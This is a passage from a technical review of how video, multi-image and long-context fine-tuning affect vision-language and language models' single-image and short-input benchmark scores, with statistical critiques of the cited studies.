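The falls of 0.40 points on MMStar and 0.21 points on POPE are well within what chance would produce. MMStar has 1,500 questions, so the standard error of the original score is √(0.6207 × 0.3793/1,500), or about 1.25 percentage points. For POPE it is about 0.34 points, assuming the usual 9,000 questions. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 1.4 times as large.

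Both versions answered the same questions, so a paired test could in principle detect a smaller change, but it would not detect the one on MMStar. The study's percentages for the 18 MMStar categories correspond to whole numbers of questions. The tuned model lost 20 correct answers in seven categories and gained 14 in six others, so at least 34 answers changed between right and wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the net result would typically be about √34, or 5.8, questions away from zero. The actual net loss of six is therefore consistent with chance.

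The breakdown shows a hint of the pattern Zhang and colleagues describe. Scores fell in all six of MMStar's perception categories, with a total of 13 fewer correct answers out of 500. The other twelve categories, which cover reasoning, mathematics and science, had a net gain of seven correct answers out of 1,000. A drop of 13 answers is weak evidence, but it is in the same direction as the MME results.

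Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its score. In *PixelBench* (2026), two training runs of Molmo2-4B that differed only in their seed scored 54.1% and 54.7% on the same 24,850 questions. That gap is larger than either of Qwen2.5-VL's drops, and Zhang and colleagues report only one score for each setting.

The gain on video was larger. Qwen2.5-VL rose from 51.19% to 54.41% on Video-MME, an increase of more than twice the standard error of the difference if the evaluation used the benchmark's usual 2,700 questions. Some of this gain may not come from better use of the video. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary video fine-tuning also raises accuracy when a model sees only the text of the question. A training method that suppressed most of this text-only gain reached nearly the same accuracy with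 the full input, so this text shortcut is avoidable.

For LLaVA-1.5, the averages do support the headline claim. Its MMStar score, calculated from the category scores, fell from 32.9% to 28.9%, a drop of about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, and its MME total fell by more than a third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier training on images and videos together partly protected Qwen2.5-VL.

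Larger models may also lose less image understanding. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model did about as well after video fine-tuning as before on most image benchmarks, and sometimes slightly better. However, the losses did not shrink steadily between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The changes were already small at 7 billion parameters, so it is hard to tell whether size protected the largest model or this family had little average loss to prevent.

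### Copying one picture to imitate a video

A model fine-tuned on sets of video frames might do badly on a single picture simply because that kind of input is unfamiliar. To test this, Zhang and colleagues copied each test picture 8, 16, 32 or 64 times and gave the copies to the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to the version trained with that number of frames. The tuned version still generally scored lower on MME, MMStar and MMBench, so the difference in the number of frames between training and testing is unlikely to be the main cause of the lower scores.

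The control does not rule out other explanations. The questions kept their original form, so a change in how the model answers yes-or-no questions would show up with 64 copies as well as with one. Further training on any 20,000 narrow examples might also cause the same damage, even if they weren't videos. A better comparison would fine-tune another copy of the model on single frames from the same videos, with the same questions wherever one frame is enough to answer them.

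Increasing the number of copies from 8 to 64 also lowered the original model's MME total from 2,360 to 2,272, its MMStar score from 60.20% to 58.00% and its MMBench score from 87.83% to 85.74%. Zhang and colleagues treat this as support for removing redundant frames from training. But the original model had not gone through their video fine-tuning, so the result only shows that redundant input lowers scores at inference.

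### Could more frames turn help into harm?

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theory of the trap, which builds on the condition that a small step on video raises image loss when the two gradients conflict. They split the video gradient for training with m frames into three parts:

g_vid(m) = g_sh + α(m) · g_tmp + ε(m)

Here g_sh is the part that images and videos share, such as learning to recognise objects, and g_tmp is the part specific to events over time. The factor α(m) sets how strongly the temporal part enters when the model sees m frames, and ε(m) is noise. If the noise averages out, the expected inner product of the image and video gradients is

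ρ_sh − α(m) · ρ_tmp

where ρ_sh measures how well the shared part agrees with the image gradient, and ρ_tmp how strongly the temporal part conflicts with it. If α(m) grows with the number of frames, the expected inner product can fall from positive (cooperation) to negative (conflict).

Suppose ρ_sh is 0.3, ρ_tmp is 0.1 and α(m) is m/8. The expected inner product is then 0.2 with 8 frames, 0.1 with 16, −0.1 with 32 and −0.5 with 64. In this example, training with 8 or 16 frames improves the model's performance on photographs, while training with 32 or more reduces it.

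The algebra is sound, but Zhang and colleagues computed no gradients and measured none of the quantities in it. They assume that the shared part helps images, the temporal part does not, the noise cancels out, and α(m) never falls as frames are added. They present the argument as a set of conditions under which the trade-off could arise, not as a complete account of what happens inside the model.

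If the theory is right, image scores should fall as the number of training frames increases. The table gives the scores, in percent, for the two models with 7 billion weights. Dashes mark scores missing from the study's tables.

| Training frames | Qwen2.5-VL, MMStar | Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | LLaVA-1.5, MMStar | LLaVA-1.5, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video fine-tuning | 62.07 | 88.03 | 32.93 | – |
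| 8 | 61.67 | 87.82 | 28.87 | 71.69 |
| 16 | 62.00 | 87.93 | 28.47 | 72.78 |
| 32 | 62.20 | 88.20 | 29.40 | 73.40 |
| 64 | 62.27 | 87.89 | – | – |
| Adaptive, about 11 on average | 62.33 | 88.20 | 32.47 | 75.66 |

With a fixed number of frames, the scores mostly rise as that number increases. The increases for Qwen2.5-VL are too small to mean much, but they do not support the theory, and LLaVA-1.5 gained 1.7 points on POPE between 8 and 32 frames. On the benchmarks not shown, Qwen2.5-VL's MME score stayed below the original model's at every frame count, and its MMBench score rose and then fell.

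Another model was trained on far more frames per video with no visible drop in image scores. *Molmo2* (2026) ended training with 2,000 steps on up to 384 frames per video. The average over 11 image benchmarks was 80.5% without this stage and 80.6% with it. Accuracy on questions about long videos rose from 64.4% to 67.4%, but the model's video captions got worse. Training on many frames therefore does not always harm image understanding, though image scores may have held up here because still images remained in the training mixture throughout.

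Gradient conflict may not reliably predict losses in general. Jiang (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, examined 63 training configurations of models that both interpret and generate images. Conflict between the gradients for the two tasks did not predict the eventual trade-off, and suppressing the conflict left the trade-off unchanged. Images and video may behave differently, but the result is a reason to measure the gradients before relying on the theory.

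### Choosing the number of frames for each question

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy called Hybrid-Frame, which gives each training example only as many frames as it seems to need. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is given the question and answer but not the video, and chooses 8, 16, 32 or 64 frames. It is instructed to consider how long the event lasts, how continuous the motion is, whether the answer depends on cause and effect, how objects interact and how much fine detail matters. It assigned 8 frames to 77% of the 74,500 question-and-answer pairs and 64 frames to only 137, for an average of about 11 frames per pair.

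For Qwen2.5-VL, the image results are too close to distinguish the versions. The adaptive version answered one more MMStar question correctly than the version trained on 64 frames, and it tied with the 32-frame version on POPE. The largest differences were on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos. The adaptive version scored 55.12% against the 32-frame version's 51.44% when both saw 32 frames, and 55.91% against 51.44% in the matching comparison at 64 frames. With the usual 900 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 2.4 points, so these gains are only suggestive.

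The benefit for LLaVA-1.5 was clearer. The adaptive version came within half a point of the original model on MMStar and beat every fixed setting by at least three points. It also had the best POPE score after fine-tuning. On Video-MME it did worse, scoring 52.41% against 59.90% for the version trained on 32 frames. The 59.90% is surprising and needs to be replicated before others rely on it, since no version of the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored above 56% when it was also limited to 8 frames in testing.

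Using fewer frames cannot by itself explain why the adaptive version did better. It averaged 11 frames, which is between 8 and 16, and LLaVA-1.5 did worse at both of those settings. Matching the number of frames to the question may help, or the result may be due to chance. Assigning the same mix of frame counts at random would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study did not test this.

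### Keeping still images in the training data

Other developers have tried the replay that this study left out. *SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5* (2025), which describes a family of video models, reports the most direct test. The developers trained a model with 1 billion weights on 600,000 video examples and varied the number of image examples they added. In the table, TextVQA and OCRBench measure how well a model reads text in images.

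| Image examples per video example | TextVQA | OCRBench | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 61.6 | 53.2 |
| 0.5 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 53.7 |
| 1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 69.7 | 68.2 | 54.4 |
| 3 | 69.3 | 68.0 | 54.0 |

Adding just one image for every two videos raised the TextVQA score by five points without lowering the video score. The number of videos stayed the same, so the versions with images also had more training examples in total. The extra examples probably don't explain the whole gain, since going from one image per video to three changed little.

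The same work shows that video training can improve image understanding. At 7 billion weights, the version trained on images and then on images and videos together beat the image-only version on eight of nine image benchmarks. The gap remained when the developers gave an image-only model a second round of training on images. Image training can also improve video understanding. In *OneThinker* (2025), leaving image questions out of joint training severely lowered accuracy on video questions, which its developers attribute to the higher quality and greater variety of the image questions.

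Replay protects some abilities better than others. *Cambrian-S* (2025) trained its models on images, then on 3 million video examples mixed with a sample of the earlier image data. It reports image scores before and after the video stage for four model sizes. The table gives averages for tests of reading text and charts, and for "vision-centric" tests, which cover spatial relations and visual detail.

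| Weights in the backbone | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 56.0 → 52.1 | 41.2 → 45.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 68.0 → 64.2 | 54.4 → 54.6 |
| 3 billion | 72.0 → 69.6 | 59.0 → 62.5 |
| 7 billion | 79.1 → 75.5 | 66.3 → 67.0 |

Reading got worse at every model size, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On DocVQA, a test of reading scanned documents, the largest model fell from 90.6% to 85.6%. One possible cause is the level of detail in the training data. Cambrian-S represents a still image with up to 7,290 tokens but a video frame with only 64, too few to preserve small print. If so, the damage comes from training on low-detail images, and the number of frames matters less. The next training stage fits this explanation. It doubled the frames from 64 to 128, again with some still images included, and the largest model's average for text and charts barely changed, at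 75.2%. Its vision-centric average rose to 70.5% after that stage, which concentrated on questions about sizes, distances and directions in filmed rooms.

SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-S kept the vision encoder frozen, so their losses arose in the connector and the backbone. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *MoE-ViE* that an encoder can also lose image ability. After they trained one on images, fine-tuning it on video alone substantially lowered its accuracy at classifying photographs. Mixing images into the video data recovered only part of the loss and also limited the gains on video, a less favourable result than in SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5.

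Anchoring worked better. The researchers kept a copy of the image-trained encoder as a teacher, took one random frame from each video and added the penalty

1 − cos(S, T)

where S and T are the outputs of the new encoder and the teacher for that frame. The researchers also froze most of the encoder's feed-forward networks, on the reasoning that these store what the encoder knows about individual pictures. Each measure helped to preserve image accuracy, and the combination gave the best results on both images and video. It worked only if they also froze the feed-forward layers of the text encoder that trains alongside the vision encoder. Otherwise the text encoder drifted while the penalty held the vision encoder in place, and image accuracy fell sharply.

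## Preference training on several images and its effect on single-image tasks

Besides videos, people give models sets of separate images, for example to compare two photographs or find one receipt among five. Developers have tried to teach models these tasks with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Performance on single images fell most clearly after supervised fine-tuning, while the changes after DPO were small and mixed.

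### The DPO loss

Each training example has one or more images m, a question q, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | m, q) / π_ref(y_w | m, q)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | m, q) / π_ref(y_l | m, q)] )

Here π_θ(y | m, q) is the probability the model assigns to answer y with its current weights θ, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy from before preference training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, usually 0.1, sets how soon the loss levels off as the model moves away from the frozen copy.

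Each logarithm measures how much more probable training has made an answer. At the start both are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between how much training changes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. If β is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and the rejected answer's by 25, the loss drops to 0.13, even though the chosen answer has become about 150 times less probable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *MDPO* that chosen answers often become less probable during multimodal DPO.

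### Learning preferences without looking

Nothing in the formula forces the model to use the image. If rejected answers tend to be less plausible or worded differently, the model can lower the loss from the text alone. Wang and colleagues tested this by training two versions of Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 preference pairs, one with the images and one with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a test of whether models invent details, the version trained without images did about as well, or slightly better.

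The proposed remedy, mDPO, adds a second loss that keeps the answer the same and changes the image, training the model to prefer the original image to a randomly cropped one. A third term penalizes the model if the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was at the start of training. Ordinary DPO lowered Bunny's hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 58% to 56%, and mDPO lowered it to 42%. Part of the improvement may come from Bunny saying less. On AMBER, another hallucination test, the share of objects in the image that it mentioned fell from 75.6% to 67.4%.

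The problem persists. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) found that removing a helpful caption from the input barely changed the preferences learned through DPO and two of its variants. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), a model given contradictory evidence in a text and an image tended to follow whichever came second. DPO made it rely less on the image when the image came second, but even more on the text when the text came second.

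Better scores after multi-image DPO therefore don't prove that a model has learned to attend to several images. Stable single-image scores don't prove it either, since they could mean that training changed little about how the model processes images.

### Building several images out of one

Preference data about several images are scarce, so Liu, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-DPO*, made them from ordinary single-image questions. They added unrelated pictures and changed the question to name the relevant one, as in "In Image 1, what is ...?" The pictures appear in one of three arrangements:

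- a sequence of two to five separate images
- a grid of two to nine images merged into one
- a small picture laid over a larger one

The chosen answer is the correct one from the original dataset. To find a rejected answer, Liu and colleagues let the model answer and measure how much of its attention to the images goes to the right picture or region:

R = attention to the target / attention to all the images

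If R is at or below a threshold, the answer is used as a rejected one. For sequences, the threshold is 0.7 with two images, 0.6 with three and 0.5 with four or five. This rule considers only where the model's attention fell, so a correct answer can be rejected. A later filter removes about 5% of the pairs, including those whose two answers are almost identical. The training loss also includes a small term that directly rewards the chosen answer, which works against the fall in probability described above.

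The average score on five multi-image benchmarks rose by 3.0 points for LLaVA-1.5 (from 40.4% to 43.4%) and by 4.3 points for InternLM-XC2.5 (from 53.6% to 57.9%), a newer model that had already been trained on several images at once. About half of InternLM-XC2.5's gain came from an 11.1-point improvement on Mantis-Eval. That test has only 217 questions, so the standard error of the improvement is nearly 5 points.

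LLaVA-1.5's gains are hard to interpret because its initial scores were close to those of random guessing. *MANTIS* (2024), which introduced Mantis-Eval, reports that random guessing scores 38.1% on BLINK and 48.9% on NLVR2, a test of statements about pairs of photographs. LLaVA-1.5 began at 37.1% and 52.1%. Differences in testing procedure can also evidently change a score more than the training does, since *MANTIS* reports 31.3% for LLaVA-1.5 on Mantis-Eval, while Liu and colleagues report 41.9% for the same model before their training.

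### Behind the "minimal effect"

Liu and colleagues describe the effect on single images as minimal. These are their scores before and after MIA-DPO.

| Test | What it covers | LLaVA-1.5 | InternLM-XC2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | Mixed visual questions | 32.9 → 32.9 | 59.7 → 61.1 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 66.6 → 67.6 | 96.3 → 96.2 |
| MM-Vet | Open questions combining several skills | 30.5 → 32.1 | 48.7 → 46.7 |
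| POPE | Objects that are not there | 85.9 → 87.2 | 87.9 → 86.9 |
| MMBench | Mixed visual questions | 64.3 → 63.1 | 81.9 → 80.4 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 25.4 → 24.4 | 63.3 → 61.7 |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 55.5 → 54.7 | 81.5 → 81.6 |
| Average | | 51.6 → 51.7 | 74.2 → 73.5 |

LLaVA-1.5's average stayed flat, with scores rising on three tests, falling on three and staying the same on one. InternLM-XC2.5 scored lower on five of the seven tests, by 1 to 2 points on four of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off for this model.

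Most of these drops could be due to chance. If the tests had their usual sizes, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points on MathVista and more than 4 on MM-Vet, which has only 218 questions. For the average of all seven tests it is roughly 0.8 points, slightly more than the drop in that average. The exception is InternLM's one-point drop on POPE, which is about twice the standard error. But POPE has many questions about each picture, which makes the real uncertainty larger, and LLaVA-1.5's POPE score rose by more than InternLM's fell. Both models' scores fell on MMBench and MathVista, which suggests a real decline but doesn't establish one.

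### Single-image preferences, several-image tests

In the same study, Liu and colleagues found evidence that preference training on single images can harm performance on tasks with several images. They tested three versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other researchers had trained this way.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 | Single-image average | Multi-image average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.6 | 40.4 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 48.0 | 39.1 |
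| HA-DPO | 51.3 | 40.2 |
| POVID | 52.5 | 30.7 |

Only POVID shows a trade-off, gaining 0.9 points on single-image tasks and losing 9.7 on multi-image tasks. LLaVA-RLHF got worse at both. HA-DPO hardly changed on average, but it improved on BLINK and on MVBench, which uses video frames, and lost 7 points on Mantis-Eval.

POVID's score fell from 52.1% to 21.4% on NLVR2 and from 37.1% to 19.9% on BLINK, far below random guessing on both. A model that could no longer compare images would still guess right about half the time on NLVR2, so the likelier explanation is that POVID often gave no answer that the scoring program could read. This happened with nearly half the multi-image answers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. The drop is still a regression for anyone using the model, but better formatting might fix it.

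### Captions and searches as training data

Two later methods are meant to teach models more than finding the image named in the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Zooming from Context to Cue*, noticed that models skip images when describing a series. LLaVA-OneVision scored 74.0% on a measure of how completely it covered sets of four images, but only 10.3% for sets of eight.

CcDPO has three stages. In the first, the chosen answer joins accurate captions for every image in a set, and the rejected answer omits a caption, shortens some or swaps them between images. The second stage marks a region in each image, and the rejected answers describe other regions. The third applies the idea behind mDPO and contrasts an image that fits a description with one that contradicts it. After training, LLaVA-OneVision's coverage with eight images rose to 83.3%, though the test uses the same caption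 format as the training data.

*S2H-DPO* (Shukla, Jandial and Ross, 2026) sorts questions into three levels of difficulty, with 20,000 examples at each. Questions at the easiest level are about one named image among distractors, as in MIA-DPO. At the middle level, the model has to compare named images, for example to judge whether two people are related or to add up shapes across pictures. At the hardest level, the model has to work out which image is relevant, as in a request to caption the one with a peacock. The rejected answer there is a caption produced without knowing which object to look for.

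The table gives average scores before and after training. Each method used its own set of tests, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Model | Several images | Single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CcDPO | LLaVA-OneVision | 62.5 → 67.1 | 68.5 → 69.7 |
| CcDPO | Qwen2-VL | 63.9 → 66.6 | 73.8 → 74.1 |
| S2H-DPO | LLaVA-1.5 | 43.7 → 49.0 | 59.4 → 59.7 |
| S2H-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL | 65.7 → 68.2 | 72.7 → 73.0 |
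| S2H-DPO | Qwen3-VL (2 billion weights) | 60.3 → 62.1 | 69.4 → 69.5 |

Average scores on single-image tests did not fall, but some individual scores did. With CcDPO, LLaVA-OneVision dropped from 47.7% to 45.7% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with figures. Qwen2-VL dropped from 85.6% to 83.5% on OCRBench and from 84.1% to 82.8% on ScienceQA. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues note that their data include few examples that involve reading text. That could explain Qwen2-VL's drop on OCRBench, but LLaVA-OneVision gained 3.7 points on the same test.

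There is less single-image evidence for S2H-DPO, which was tested only on MMStar and POPE. Shukla and colleagues write that their method beats the original LLaVA-1.5 on both, but the POPE score fell from 85.9% to 85.7% after training. The two Qwen models' scores changed by less than half a point on each benchmark. The multi-image result for Qwen3-VL needs checking, since *S2H-DPO* gives 79.61% as the original model's score on Mantis-Eval in one place and on BLINK in another.

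Fine-tuning on the new examples without comparing answers produces some of the multi-image gain, but the share differs between the two methods. When Shukla and colleagues discarded the rejected answers and used ordinary fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 gained 3.2 of the 5.3 points. In the corresponding experiment by Li and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision gained 1.6 of the 4.6 points and Qwen2-VL gained 0.6 of the 2.7, so most of CcDPO's gain depended on the preference training.

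### Supervised fine-tuning on several images

*MANTIS* reports a larger trade-off from fine-tuning Idefics2, a model with 8 billion weights, on 721,000 examples, most of which involve several images. The model's average on five multi-image tests rose from 53.5% to 64.5%, while its average on six single-image tests fell from 68.0% to 65.3%. The largest fall was on TextVQA, which tests text reading, from 70.4% to 63.5%, and is far too large to be chance. ScienceQA scores fell from 86.5% to 81.3%, and MMBench scores didn't change.

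The developers blame the ScienceQA loss mainly on the training mixture, which had a smaller share of text-reading and mathematics examples than the model's earlier training. If they are right, the extra images themselves did little harm, and a different mixture would have avoided much of the loss. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) supports this explanation. It added questions about pairs of images to LLaVA-1.5's full set of 665,000 single-image examples, and the model kept its score on the image part of SEED-Bench, a general test.

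Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026), in *More Images, More Problems?*, studied why models struggle with several images. They shortened the input by a factor of four to eight by averaging neighbouring image tokens, and every model they tried became better at counting objects across images without any training. Blurring the images by a similar amount without shortening the input did not have this effect, so input length seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of images.

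They then fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on about 580,000 existing multi-image examples and 198,000 new ones generated from the object labels of single photographs. They also masked attention in the deeper half of the network so that each image's tokens could attend only to tokens from the same image, while text tokens could still attend to everything. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MuirBench, a broad multi-image test, rose from 41.7% to 51.3%. Its average over six tests rose from 54.2% to 57.1%, although its score on one of them, MMT-Bench, fell from 56.6% to 55.3%.

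The masking may not explain these results. Das and colleagues did not train a 7-billion-weight version without it. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, the masked version scored higher on their own benchmark (49.4% against 45.5%) but lower on the six existing ones (41.2% against 42.7%). The masked version also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, while the other version trained the whole backbone, so the comparison mixes two changes.

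Das and colleagues' main results cover only multi-image benchmarks. They started from a version of LLaVA-OneVision trained on single images, so it would have been easy to compare single-image performance before and after preference training. The mask blocks nothing when the input has only one image, so any harm to single-image performance would have to come from the changed weights.

### How large a loss could go unnoticed

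The preference studies are good evidence against a large general loss. If multi-image DPO regularly lowered single-image scores by five points, these averages would show it. But the studies are poor evidence about a loss of one or two points. If the two scores are treated as independent, a test at 80% accuracy needs about 12,800 questions for a one-point fall to be twice its standard error, and most of these tests have far fewer.

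Some of the tests also depend too little on the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text of the questions answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. InternLM-XC2.5's steady AI2D score after MIA-DPO is therefore weak evidence that its vision was unharmed. MMStar is a better test of vision. According to *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), models were exactly as accurate without the image on 20.2% of its questions, but coincidence alone would produce about 17%.

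Reading text was the skill that fell furthest in *MANTIS*. Among the preference studies, only the work on CcDPO tests it separately, and there one model improved and the other declined.

The training data also make a drop in single-image performance less likely. A MIA-DPO example is a single-image question with distractors, and CcDPO's first stage asks for a separate caption of each picture. Both give the model practice with individual images, much as replay would, so stable scores are weak evidence about the effect of training on images that belong together, such as the pages of a contract. S2H-DPO's harder levels require comparison and search, but its two single-image tests don't cover most single-image skills.

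All of these researchers were also testing their own methods, and MIA-DPO did less well when others tested it. Li and colleagues found that it lowered LLaVA-OneVision's multi-image average from 62.5% to 61.9% and raised Qwen2-VL's from 63.9% to 64.5%. On single images, it raised LLaVA-OneVision's average by half a point and lowered Qwen2-VL's by half a point. Shukla and colleagues found that it cut Qwen2.5-VL's multi-image average from 65.7% to 58.3%. These reruns may understate what MIA-DPO can do, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own and MIA-DPO needs new rejected answers for each model. They still make its original gains look less dependable. When a method fails to improve a model's multi-image performance, the results for that model also can't be used to judge whether such an improvement harms single-image performance.

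## Long-context training and performance on short inputs

Videos and sets of images reach the backbone as long sequences, so some of the losses described above may come from length rather than visual content. Studies of text-only models can isolate the effect of length by testing whether training on long documents makes a model worse at short ones. Two studies from 2025 seem to have opposite results.

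Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, extended two models to longer inputs and found that they scored lower on short tasks than their original versions. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, started from a model that another team had already extended and found that fine-tuning it on long examples led to better results on short tasks than fine-tuning it on short examples. These findings can both be right, because Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds of fine-tuning rather than an extended model with its original version.

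### How a longer window changes the handling of short text

Llama-3-8B originally accepted 8,192 tokens. Going further means changing its position encoding, the method by which a model represents word order. Llama's method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair. For a token at position m, pair i turns by the angle

m · b^(−2i/d)

where d is the length of the query and b is a constant called the base. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score reflects the distance between the two tokens. Positions beyond 8,192 produce angles that the model never met in training.

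One common remedy, position interpolation, divides every position by a constant. With a factor of 4, position 32,000 gets the angle that position 8,000 had before. The other common remedy is to raise the base, which slows the rotation. Both change how the model reads short text. Under interpolation by 4, two words 100 tokens apart look as if they were 25 apart. Raising the base from 500,000 to 20 million leaves the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions unchanged but slows the middle pair by a factor of √40, or about 6.3.

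Dong and colleagues measured the resulting drift by running the original and extended models on the same 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens and averaging the cosine similarity between their internal vectors. The new encoding causes the drift, and training then removes part of it. With the base raised for a 32,000-token window, the similarity was 0.92 before any further training and 0.95 after training on a billion tokens of long text. For a 128,000-token window, training raised it from 0.83 to 0.94.

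Greater drift accompanied lower accuracy in one set of runs, in which the researchers varied only the base and kept the training length at 32,000 tokens and the data at 256 million tokens. With a base of 5 million, similarity was 0.943 and accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was 62.2%, compared with 64.8% for the original model. With a base of 5 × 10²⁰, similarity was 0.856 and accuracy was 56.5%. The standard error of an MMLU score is about 0.4 points, so chance doesn't explain the decline. But no developer would choose such an extreme base. Going from 5 million to 50 million lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which suggests that most of the loss at practical settings has another cause or comes with any change to the encoding.

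Dong and colleagues also attribute the decline in short-task performance to forgetting. They tested the model at intervals during training and found that short-task scores recovered over roughly the first 32 steps (about 65 million tokens), then gradually fell. Drift alone would not predict the later fall if training keeps bringing the internal vectors closer to the original. However, the study does not fully separate forgetting from drift, because it has no run on the same text with the original length and encoding. The long text came from SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web pages, and further training on it might lower some scores at any length.

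### Replay and distillation

The researchers then tried replay, replacing half of the long text with texts of about 8,000 tokens. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, this raised accuracy from 74.1% to 78.2%, about the original level. It recovered almost half of the loss on the trivia test TriviaQA but only 0.5 of the 2.8 points lost on MMLU. On the programming test HumanEval, the original model solved 57 of 164 problems, the model trained on long text alone solved 23, and the model trained with replay solved 27.

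Their own method, LongReD, is a form of anchoring that uses the original model as a teacher. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_long + α₁ · L_short + α₂ · L_s2l

L_long is the ordinary next-word prediction loss on long texts. L_short applies to texts of 1,024 tokens. It is the negative cosine similarity between the internal vectors of the new and original models, so it falls as the vectors become more alike. It uses vectors from only a few layers, mainly those where the two models' attention differs most.

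The last part, L_s2l, is meant to carry short-text ability over to distant positions. Both models receive the same 8,192-token text, but the new model's position numbers have gaps. The opening keeps its normal positions, the ending gets positions at the far end of the new window, and the middle gets positions in between. The new model is trained to match the original model's final vectors, which are computed with normal positions. For the 32,000-token window, α₁ was 5 and α₂ was 10.

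The table compares LongReD with training on long text alone. The short-text score averages five categories covering 17 tests, and RULER again measures long-text ability.

| Model and new window | Short: original | Short: long text only | Short: LongReD | RULER: long text only | RULER: LongReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 32,000, higher base | 55.2 | 51.0 | 54.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, 32,000, interpolation | 55.2 | 49.4 | 53.9 | 82.2 | 81.2 |
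| Llama-3-8B, 128,000, higher base | 55.2 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 69.7 | 64.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, 128,000, higher base | 51.1 | 40.7 | 46.3 | 44.6 | 58.4 |

LongReD recovered most of Llama's loss and about half of Mistral's. It lowered Llama's RULER score at 128,000 tokens by almost five points, although a variant that spread the middle positions evenly reduced the drop to 1.3 points. In the first row, coding accounts for more than half of the fall in the average score on short texts.

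A further run trained on LongReD's data with the ordinary loss and averaged only 45.9 on short inputs. This is weak evidence that replay is harmful, because nearly all of the shortfall comes from reading comprehension, where scores on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP fell below 1%. The model still did well on TriviaQA, so the problem is probably the form of its answers. Over the other four categories it averaged 48.7, compared with 48.5 for long text alone, 52.9 for LongReD and 53.0 for the original model. Distillation therefore preserved much more of the original performance than training on the same data with the ordinary loss.

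Simpler methods came close. Training only the attention weights gave an average of 53.8 on short inputs and a RULER score of 85.9. This fits the finding by Zhu, Gong and colleagues that LLaVA-OneVision kept its old skills when only its attention projections changed. Averaging the extended model's weights with the original's gave 53.5 and 83.4. Merging weights had failed to restore instruction following in vision-language models, so the damage from extending the context window may be easier to reverse.

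### Fine-tuning a model that already reads long texts

Zheng and colleagues began with a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Gao, Wettig, Yen and Chen, the developers of ProLong, had extended to 512,000 tokens through continued pretraining. They fine-tuned five copies on different instruction datasets, with a budget of a billion tokens each, and tested them on nine short benchmarks. The final column omits one of these, LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

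| Dataset | Average example, in tokens | Average, nine tests | Average without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 568 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Tulu-v2 | 1,759 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| LongAlpaca | 9,358 | 58.2 | 56.9 |
| ChatQA2 | 9,548 | 58.3 | 56.9 |
| LongMIT | 78,716 | 57.8 | 56.1 |

All three long datasets beat both short ones on the full average. They lead UltraChat by 4.4 to 4.9 points but Tulu-v2 by only 0.3 to 0.9, and Tulu-v2 itself beats UltraChat by 4.1. Without LAMBADA, two of the long datasets lead Tulu-v2 by only about 0.2 points, and LongMIT falls behind it. The mathematics results are also less certain than they look. All five GSM8K scores are multiples of 1/64, and none of them is possible on the full test of 1,319 questions. If the sample was only 64 questions, ChatQA2's lead of 6.25 points over Tulu-v2 amounts to four questions.

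The results are good evidence that fine-tuning on long inputs need not be worse for short tasks than fine-tuning on short ones. They are weak evidence that length itself helps, because the datasets also differ in subject, answer style and quality. A fairer test would train on two versions of one long dataset, the original and a copy with the documents cut down to the passages needed for each answer. The results also don't include a score for the model before fine-tuning, so some or all of the five fine-tuned versions may be worse than the original.

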